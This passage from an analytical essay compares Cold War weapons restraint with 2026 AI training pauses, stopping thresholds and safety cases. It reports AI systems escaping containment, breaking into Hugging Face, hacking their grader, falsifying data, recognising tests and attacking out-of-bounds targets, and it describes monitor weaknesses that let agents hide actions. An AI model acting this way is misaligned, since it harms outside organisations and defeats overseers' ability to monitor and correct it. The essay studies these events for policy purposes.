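The Soviets' reasons for continuing are harder to establish because the records of the decision remain closed. Many people in the programme believed that the Americans had never really stopped. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he believed this until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. The Americans may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had fed Moscow false hints of a secret biological programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas discuss his report, but nobody has shown how much any such hints influenced Soviet leaders.

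Ambition inside the Soviet system probably mattered too. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the military and the Communist Party in the early 1970s that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and military money was a way to catch up. The convention's lack of inspections removed an obstacle. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled that the generals were content to sign it because nobody could check whether they complied.

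If the Soviets continued their programme mainly because they distrusted the Americans, inspections in both countries might have helped. If they continued because scientists and generals wanted the work, even perfect proof of American restraint might have made no difference. Neither explanation suggests that the Soviets would have stopped if the United States had kept its weapons. A continuing American programme would have confirmed their suspicions and given Ovchinnikov a better argument for more money.

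Nixon's decision was defensible even though the Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale. It would have been defensible even if he had known in 1969 everything that came out later, because American anthrax would not have protected Americans from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines and better detection might have, and his decision allowed both. He still had nuclear weapons for deterrence. Critics could fairly say that the United States was lucky never to face these weapons in a war, but it would also have needed luck with an arsenal of its own. The stronger criticism is that Washington signed a treaty it couldn't check and was slow to find out how badly the Soviets were breaking it.

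### How far the likeness with AI goes

Someone who argues for racing may be wrong that a rival exists, as the Allies were about Germany for most of the war. The rival may also be real, as the Soviet Union was in 1950, or may sign an agreement and carry on in secret, as the Soviets did after 1972. But even when a rival was building a weapon, that alone didn't show that the United States had to build it too. York's case and the case for Nixon's decision both depend on what the country would have lost by getting the weapon late or not at all, which Truman never asked about.

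Chinese and American officials have equally good historical grounds for doubting each other's promises to stop. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, is the more worrying precedent because it could hide behind real civilian work, as a secret AI project could hide in an ordinary data centre. Hydrogen bombs were harder to hide because a country had to explode one before it could rely on the design. AI developers have no equivalent test that the whole world would notice.

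The United States could risk restraint in 1950 and 1969 because it had another weapon that would do, and this is where the comparison with AI is weakest. If superintelligence could disable nuclear forces, as Aschenbrenner expects, a country without it might have nothing to fall back on. York's argument also depended on a stockpile taking years to build. A company can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of machines almost at once, so being five months late could matter much more than it would have in 1956, especially if the first country's AI was already improving itself.

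Giving up AI would also sacrifice more peacetime benefits. The General Advisory Committee said the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen use except as a weapon. When Nixon gave up germ weapons, he let vaccine research continue, so patients lost no cures. AI companies, by contrast, have customers, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might save lives, an argument with no equivalent for anthrax weapons.

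Other differences favour restraint. A hydrogen bomb in a Soviet bunker harmed nobody until someone decided to use it, so the Americans could hope to deter its owner. Deterrence doesn't help against an AI system that its own makers can't control. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because germs can escape from the people who grow them, as they did at Sverdlovsk, where they killed Soviet citizens. A government that thinks its own AI might escape has a reason to stop that Truman didn't have, since few people in 1950 thought an American hydrogen bomb was likely to destroy America by accident.

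## What rivals did when AI developers held back in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 because its own AI had escaped the systems meant to contain it. Anthropic kept a finished model off the market in the spring and postponed training a new one in the autumn. These delays are the closest thing to a direct test of the race argument, although they were all short and nobody designed them as experiments. If rivals continue regardless of what others do, they should have kept going while OpenAI and Anthropic waited, and benefited from it.

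| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Stated reason | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview | From April; a similar model went on general release on 9 June | Its skill at hacking | Selected organisations used it |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks, described on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Some research, under stricter controls |
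| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | From November to January at the earliest | More time for security and alignment | Other research and development |

### Mythos and the rival that caught up

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before hackers had a model as capable. In June the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, judged the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was less sure how much the model helped in finding them. So Anthropic was probably turning down sales of a model its competitors couldn't yet match. The wait lasted about two months, until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of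 the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Withholding a model costs a company revenue, but its own researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Rivals may therefore gain customers but little advantage in research.

On 7 August, about four months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This gives some support to the claim that a rival will develop similarly dangerous models anyway, since OpenAI had presumably been working on Astra for some time and Anthropic's caution did not lead it to drop the project. But OpenAI also slowed Astra's development when it saw the test results, as its own safety framework required, which one would not expect if rivals went ahead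 regardless.

### OpenAI's two pauses

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's summer slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Even after the pause, new monitoring systems will keep using computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

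Not all of OpenAI's competitors slowed down with it. PYMNTS contrasted it with Meta in an article titled *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic, however, had accidents of its own that summer, and it froze the settings of some of its training environments and paused training it considered non-essential. So for part of the summer, two of the leading American rivals were holding back some of their work because of what their own models had done.

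The summer pause doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much commercially. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, less than five weeks after saying it would slow the model's development. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers used Astra so heavily that OpenAI ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

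When Altman raised the idea of a slowdown with his staff that same week, he warned that some other laboratories might not join, according to Ghaffary and Metz in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. Before any agreement was reached, a research model escaped its restricted environment on 20 September and contacted a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI responded by ceasing to train and evaluate its most capable models or run them with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one.

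OpenAI's pause covered only internal development, so ordinary users would have noticed nothing, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its researchers' safety concerns. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

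In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman do not quantify the competitive setback from the September pause. If each day of the pause delayed progress by a full day, the pause would have used up about an eighth of a three-month lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, since people could still plan and write code.

Rivals had little time to respond because OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, when it was nearly half over. A competitor that wanted to match it would have had to decide within days, and none could have exploited it by training a new frontier model in the time left.

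### Six weeks, or two or three days

Anthropic's autumn delay is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei mainly wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during the delay, according to Reuters. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January.

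Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland's median estimate is that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. While the big run is delayed, researchers can improve their methods and test them on smaller models, so the run that begins in January should be better than the one that would have begun in November. The AI Futures Project sees a similar weakness in pauses that a government might impose, because companies could spend the time generating data to train on afterwards.

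Amodei and Lifland may both be right, since they are measuring different things. Customers may have to wait six weeks longer for the next Claude, and some will go elsewhere, but the date when somebody builds a dangerous system barely changes.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week pretraining delay but should achieve more. Anthropic will apply the wait, as an experiment, to each model that advances the frontier, so the lost time adds up, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once. Lifland estimates the total lost time at two to four weeks if Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, and at months for the longer wait that Amodei recommends.

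The measure that reduces a company's sales the most may improve safety the least. The most effective measure slows the company's own research, which is where a company worried about rivals most fears falling behind.

Reuters attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 partly to investor pressure, yet the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have agreed with Lifland that the delay was minor. Still, the rise is one clear case that counts against the claim that the market would punish a listed AI company for a modest safety delay.

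### The releases went on

The products on sale in 2026 gave little sign that any developer was slowing down. After the September pause and the halted rollout of GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month it had been due to start the delayed training run. Google's Gemini 4 was also available by early December. However, Reuters reports that Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one of them.

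These releases are weak evidence that the pauses were fake, because a company can release a model months after training it. They are better evidence that the pauses were small compared with the companies' other work. OpenAI said of the summer pause that it "did not halt all research".

It is hard to say who "went on regardless", because both OpenAI and its competitors kept releasing models during OpenAI's pauses. When Altman welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, he said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to The Free Press Journal. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing". Rivals that agree in principle to slow down somewhat, and then keep releasing models, have not yet shown what they would do if one of them stopped.

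### Taking the companies' word for it

Outsiders could confirm very little of this while it was happening. In August OpenAI would not say when its slowdown had begun or when it planned to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A competitor that waited for this announcement before resuming its own training would have restarted three weeks after OpenAI.

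Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined some of OpenAI's safeguards and found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

Outsiders never saw Anthropic's plans, so even if it honestly reports delaying a training run by six weeks, they can't confirm that the run would otherwise have started in November. A company that was short of chips, or whose new method wasn't ready, could describe an ordinary postponement as a safety measure. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and the embedded evaluators who began work there in the autumn are in a good position to find out. Google's managers, who would have to decide whether to wait too, don't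 have that access.

OpenAI, which can't see its rivals' standards either, has begun publishing its models' perplexity to give the industry a common measure of progress. But it calculates the figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them, Diario TI notes.

Antitrust law may also discourage companies from saying that they are responding to each other. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI attributed its September pause to an accident, and Anthropic said it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. If the other's example had influenced either company, that company would have had good legal reason not to say so in its announcement.

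### The American lead over China

Amodei's estimate that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months fits Epoch AI's benchmark comparison from the start of 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Comparisons like this can mislead when companies hold models back. While Mythos was available only to selected organisations, comparing the models on general sale would have understated the American lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. The uncertainty is large compared with the delays. If Anthropic had been the only American developer and had lost the full six weeks, it would have given up between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. On Lifland's estimate of two or three days, the loss would be less than 2%. Since the other American companies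 kept working, the country's lead probably didn't shrink even by that much.

Chinese developers did not stop. By late July, a Chinese company had released Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, Inc. Russia reported. American companies were then dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, and their employees were asking for a way to slow down. Dean Ball, who leads strategic forecasting at OpenAI, said such models could undermine the business of the leading laboratories. But Kimi K3's developers must have begun work on it well before OpenAI's summer pause, so its release doesn't show how they would respond to American restraint.

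The AI Futures Project argues that a longer American slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to steal and could train only on the answers of weaker models. If Chinese progress didn't depend on American work, a four-month pause by every American company would cut an eight-month American lead to four months. If half of China's speed came from copying, and the copying stopped at once, Chinese companies would make only two months' progress during the pause and the lead would fall to six months.

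A pause in training would not stop the copying at once, though, because Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on sale. Withholding a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, immediately denies them that model's answers, and better security immediately limits theft. Fixing its internal systems was some of the most useful work Anthropic did to limit copying during its six-week delay, and it might slow a Chinese competitor more than the delay helps it catch up.

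None of this has been properly tested. Measuring how much Chinese progress depends on American progress would require all the leading American companies to slow down for long enough that any effect on the gap between the two countries stood out from its ordinary variation of several months.

### A hotline and an accord

The American and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown in September, but that same month they agreed on a smaller measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps to set it up, which were announced around the time of a Chinese state visit. Amodei applauded the hotline in a footnote to his November essay.

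A hotline could reduce the risk that a government mistakes another country's runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack, even though it wouldn't limit what either country builds. Governments could also use it to share evidence of danger with a rival that might dismiss a public warning as a trick. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests that August, although both went on building missiles for decades. This suggests that a government determined to compete can still accept a measure that helps both sides, provided neither loses its place in the race.

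The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does something similar among American companies. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed it with Trump on 29 September. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Nadella attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that it also leaves each company to find its own auditor and sets no common testing method.

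On 3 December officials and the companies added some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for making sure that they don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
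- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have had an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

These deadlines will test whether six rivals can keep the same promise at the same time, which matters for any later agreement to slow down. The accord doesn't require a slower pace, so meeting the deadlines won't show whether the six would accept one. A company could meet them all and still train its next model faster than the last. The auditors may matter more than the deadlines. Once every signatory has an outsider checking its controls, letting the same outsider confirm that a training run had stopped would be a fairly small step, and the companies could then believe one another's announcements.

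### What a short delay can test

It is hard to learn much from these delays because a rival determined to race and one willing to cooperate would both have behaved much as the companies did. Neither would abandon a model because a competitor had stopped training for 11 days, and either might announce a delay of its own after an accident.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a particular rival would continue whatever happened, and a 20% chance that it would stop if others really did. Suppose also that over a few months the determined rival has a 30% chance of announcing a safety delay for its own reasons, and the cooperative one a 40% chance. If the rival then announces a delay, the chance that it is the determined kind falls to

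(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 75%.

That change is small and the figures are invented, but it would matter to a developer close to the point of stopping. In the earlier model, with v at 0.9, a developer with four-fifths of its rival's risk should never stop if the rival has an 80% chance of building, but should stop at a danger of 50% if that chance is 75%. Most of the argument about racing concerns the chance that the rival builds, which the events of 2026 could change by only a few percentage points.

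The events of 2026 count against the broad claim that a developer loses its place if it holds back at all. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about two months and in November completed the largest stock market flotation on record. OpenAI paused twice and still had more demand for Astra than it could serve. The narrower claim, that a developer would lose its place if it stopped for many months while others continued, remains untested because no developer has done so.

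A better test would need a delay of at least several months that the developer announced in advance and outside evaluators confirmed while it lasted. Rivals would then know that they could gain by continuing, and they would have time to decide whether to pause too. Anthropic may come closer to such a test in January, when it must either start its training run or extend its delay. Its 14-day wait is a less demanding test, because OpenAI and Google could adopt the same rule within weeks if fear of doing it alone has been holding them back.

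## Whether a threshold for stopping can be set in advance

In January Anthropic will judge for itself whether its security and alignment work is good enough to start its delayed training run. A stopping threshold is meant to leave less to that kind of judgement, because the developer names in advance the finding that would make it stop. Outsiders can rely on the threshold only if people can observe the finding and the developer has committed to a specific response. Somebody with nothing to gain from continuing has to judge whether the finding has occurred. The developer also needs a reason to keep its word once the finding occurs and stopping has become expensive.

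### Compton's three in a million

The best-known numerical limit of this kind comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a few physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might start nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in The American Weekly, a newspaper supplement, that Compton had decided to go no further if the chance of such a fire was above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. He reportedly told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

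If Compton meant that, his limit applied whether or not the Germans continued. But he overlooked that a bomb able to ignite the atmosphere would have been just as dangerous if the Germans built it. An American halt would have prevented the catastrophe only if the Germans failed or also stopped out of fear.

The evidence that Compton said this is mixed. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, knows of no correction from Compton and infers that he did say it, because he would surely have corrected a story in which he gambled with humanity. But Compton died in 1962, so he had only about three years to correct it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, wrote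 in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he gave Kent a different explanation through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. Compton may well have named some such limit, but there is no good evidence that the project used it.

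The Los Alamos physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared two rates rather than calculating a probability: how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy into hot air, and how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that every close collision between nitrogen nuclei causes a reaction. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. A bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material to heat enough air to that temperature, and the first bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium.

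Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the physicists' report to 1946, a year after the first test, though Bethe insisted that they had settled the question before the test. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way, but as Kent points out, nobody could derive three in a million, or any other figure, from that.

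Their ratio was a much better guide than Compton's number because they understood the process well enough to know which quantity mattered and what value of it would mean disaster. Nobody has a theory of AI that identifies such a quantity, so people who want a stopping threshold have to use cruder substitutes.

### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", and the text made no exception for what rivals might do.

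The companies did better at publishing safety frameworks, the easier part of this promise, than at the harder part. By GovAI's count, Anthropic and 11 other companies had published one by early 2026. But each company wrote its own thresholds, and the governments appointed nobody to judge whether a company had crossed one. Anthropic has since withdrawn its pledge to pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added clauses that depend on their rivals' behaviour.

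### Doubling the rate of progress

Most of these frameworks are based on capabilities, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster, though it isn't always easy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company crosses its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also does so if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI capabilities and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

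Anthropic explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together is like a 9-fold increase in scale. Growth of this kind multiplies, so two normal years bring

9 × 9 = 81-fold,

and a developer that gets there in one year has doubled the rate. Many people would take "double" to mean an 18-fold increase, but that is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

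AI that speeds up research on algorithms may do nothing for the supply of chips. If computing power goes on tripling each year, this is what the example implies:

| Speed of algorithmic progress | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Combined gain in a year | Overall rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | Normal |
| Twice normal | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 times normal |
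| Three times normal | 3× | 27× | 81× | Twice normal |

AI would therefore have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress before Anthropic crossed the threshold. It would probably have to more than triple researchers' productivity, since doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

To apply the threshold, Anthropic also has to compare the pace it sees with the pace it would expect if AI had contributed little, and nobody can observe that second pace. It revised the definition in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so even well-informed outsiders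 could not have told whether the rate had at least doubled.

A company can also move a threshold. Anthropic had planned to require stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 it decided that this ability didn't call for them. Instead, it would test such a model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. Other revisions made the policy stricter, such as one in March 2025 that added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Anthropic may have been learning, but its incentives make that hard to judge. GovAI reports that when crossing a threshold would have meant very costly safeguards or a pause, the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. It therefore matters more who decides whether a threshold has been crossed when the required action is harsher.

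### How OpenAI applied its Critical threshold

OpenAI set a clearer threshold and a firmer response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classed a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was then to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The 2023 version was somewhat stricter, allowing further work on a model only if safeguards had already brought the risk below critical.

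OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had Critical ability. It paused the Astra work that failed to meet new security controls and let the rest continue. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September.

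The finding was based on clearly observable behavior. In one test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown software flaws. In another, it built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. The threshold also had a practical effect, since it delayed OpenAI.

But OpenAI decided when Astra had crossed the threshold, how much work "halt" covered, and when the safeguards were sufficient. Its leaders can reject the advice of their safety group, although a committee of the board oversees them. In 2025 the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August, with models at or near that level.

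### Limits on probability

A limit on the probability of catastrophe would at least apply to the danger itself. In the simple model of a developer and a rival, the developer should stop once that probability passes a break-even level, and a capability matters only as evidence of how high the probability is.

Kent's paper is mainly about what happens when nobody agrees on a limit beforehand. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a new particle collider in 2000, some people feared that it might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to dismiss this. They also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. From this, one group calculated that on fairly cautious assumptions the risk was at most about 1 in 10,000, and said this left "a comfortable margin of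 error".

Another group's main limit was 1 in 50 million. Multiplied by the six billion people then alive, that still allows

6,000,000,000 / 50,000,000 = 120

expected deaths. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk was probably far smaller. Still, Kent calculates that to match ordinary policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be below about one in a million billion a year. After he complained, the first group withdrew its reassuring remarks, but as far as he knows Brookhaven never asked for a new authorisation based on the revised paper. He wants people to agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

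AI developers have no equivalent of the Moon to cite as evidence, so any estimate of the risk depends heavily on opinion. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative ceiling of a 1% risk of catastrophe a month. If one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.01% and another puts it at 20%, the ordinary average is about 10%, so the company must hold back. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining very different probabilities, is about 0.45%, so the company may continue. Whoever sets a probability limit therefore also has to choose the assessors and the formula for combining their estimates in advance, or the company and its regulator will argue about both when the results come in.

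### Whether the Hugging Face break-in crossed a line

An incident has already happened, so it requires no forecast. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with some extremely hard problems. According to Amodei, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

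None of this crossed a threshold at which OpenAI had promised to halt. Its thresholds were based on what a model can do rather than what it has done, and it had not rated any model before Astra as Critical. It defined "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the break-in hurt nobody and cost little. OpenAI had promised only to review its safeguards if it found they weren't working as expected. Yet it had already warned in the 2025 framework that a model able to get around measures such as sandboxing, which confines it to a sealed environment, could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

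OpenAI paused some training anyway and concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It deserves credit for acting when no rule required it to. But a company that decides on its response after the event also chooses how long the response lasts and what it covers.

A better rule would be easy to write. A developer could promise that if one of its models breaks into another organisation's computers without permission, the developer will stop training similar models until outside investigators have explained the cause. The victim could confirm the break-in, and the developer would already have committed to a response. This rule would probably have stopped some training at both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. But it would work only for dangers that give a warning, and an AI system capable of taking over might not cause a small accident first. It would also give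 companies a reason to test or report less, unless the law required testing and reporting.

### Testing a model that recognises tests

Rodriguez's point that Astra often recognised when it was being tested comes from Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Apollo's work. Apollo had access to a near-final version for three days and could read the model's written reasoning on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100.

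Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, which look like an enormous improvement, were not substantial evidence that it was either aligned or misaligned. Apollo had little time, and in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning included statements that it was probably being tested. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, which is a fair summary of Apollo's view but not of everything outsiders found.

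It may seem that Apollo could have set aside the samples in which Astra noticed the test and relied on the rest. Suppose that a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests and mentions being tested in 500 of them. If it really didn't suspect anything in the other 500, testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about

3 / 500 = 0.6%

of the time in similar situations. But a model can notice something without writing it down. If only 50 of those samples were truly free of suspicion, the limit rises to about 6%, and nobody knows which figure to use.

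The British government's AI Security Institute had the opposite problem, because it saw Astra behave badly. It gave the model hard, simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, so perhaps it would not do this to real targets. This did not reassure the institute, because in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

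OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but people deciding on a stopping threshold need to know whether it behaves well enough.

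If tests can't settle that, a company can try to catch misbehaviour as it happens, mainly by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI monitors Astra this way whenever the model uses tools, but it found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations. That limit could become a useful threshold for stopping, but OpenAI has not said what it is.

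### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case avoids some of these difficulties by placing the burden on the developer. If the tests are ambiguous, the developer has failed to make its case and has to wait. Rodriguez compares this to making builders prove that a skyscraper is sound before they add more floors. She likes that the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem does, whether a day or several years. A safety case can also take in evidence that nobody foresaw. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024 when it replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from its thresholds. The break-in at Hugging Face somewhat supports that reasoning.

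Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks this is the wrong approach for now, even if a "magic box" could determine whether releasing a model would do direct harm. Thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for one, from a company that never released it. Westover also compares waiting for a model to become dangerous to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave.

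Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under pressure from companies to approve models, and dangerous development would continue with "a stamp of approval".

The objection about theft holds against a rule that covers only releases. OpenAI's Critical threshold already applies to development, and a safety case could too, provided it had to address security. The lack of a science of risk assessment is a more serious problem, but it doesn't automatically favour the companies. If nobody can make a compelling case, a strict judge would reject every case and development would stop, which is close to what Westover wants. The prediction that companies will get approval depends on the judges being weak, but it is reasonable after the release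 of Astra, which its own maker judged safe enough.

Westover suggests a stopgap of rules that need much less judgement, like the AI Futures Project's limits on computing power and on the use of newer models. An inspector can check a model's age far more easily than its safety. But a simple rule slows safe and dangerous developers equally, and even good test results would not exempt anyone. That seems acceptable for a year or two while people learn to assess the risk, but not permanently.

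### Why a promise to stop is hard to believe

Even a clear threshold is useless if the developer won't act on it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the underlying problem in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a machine detects that intention at midnight, the money will be in your account by morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

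By the afternoon you will already have the million or have missed it, so you will have no reason to drink. You know that tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Kavka ruled out tricks such as signing a contract that would punish you for not drinking.

A developer that promises to stop at a threshold gets much of the benefit early. Careful researchers may join it, and legislators may see less need to act. By the time it reaches the threshold, it has already had those benefits, and only the cost of stopping remains. Suppose that being believed is worth $5 billion to a company, that a halt would cost it $50 billion, and that it has a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold. The expected cost of the promise is $2.5 billion, so it is well worth making. But if the company cares only about money, once it reaches the threshold it will keep the promise only if breaking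 it would cost more than $50 billion.

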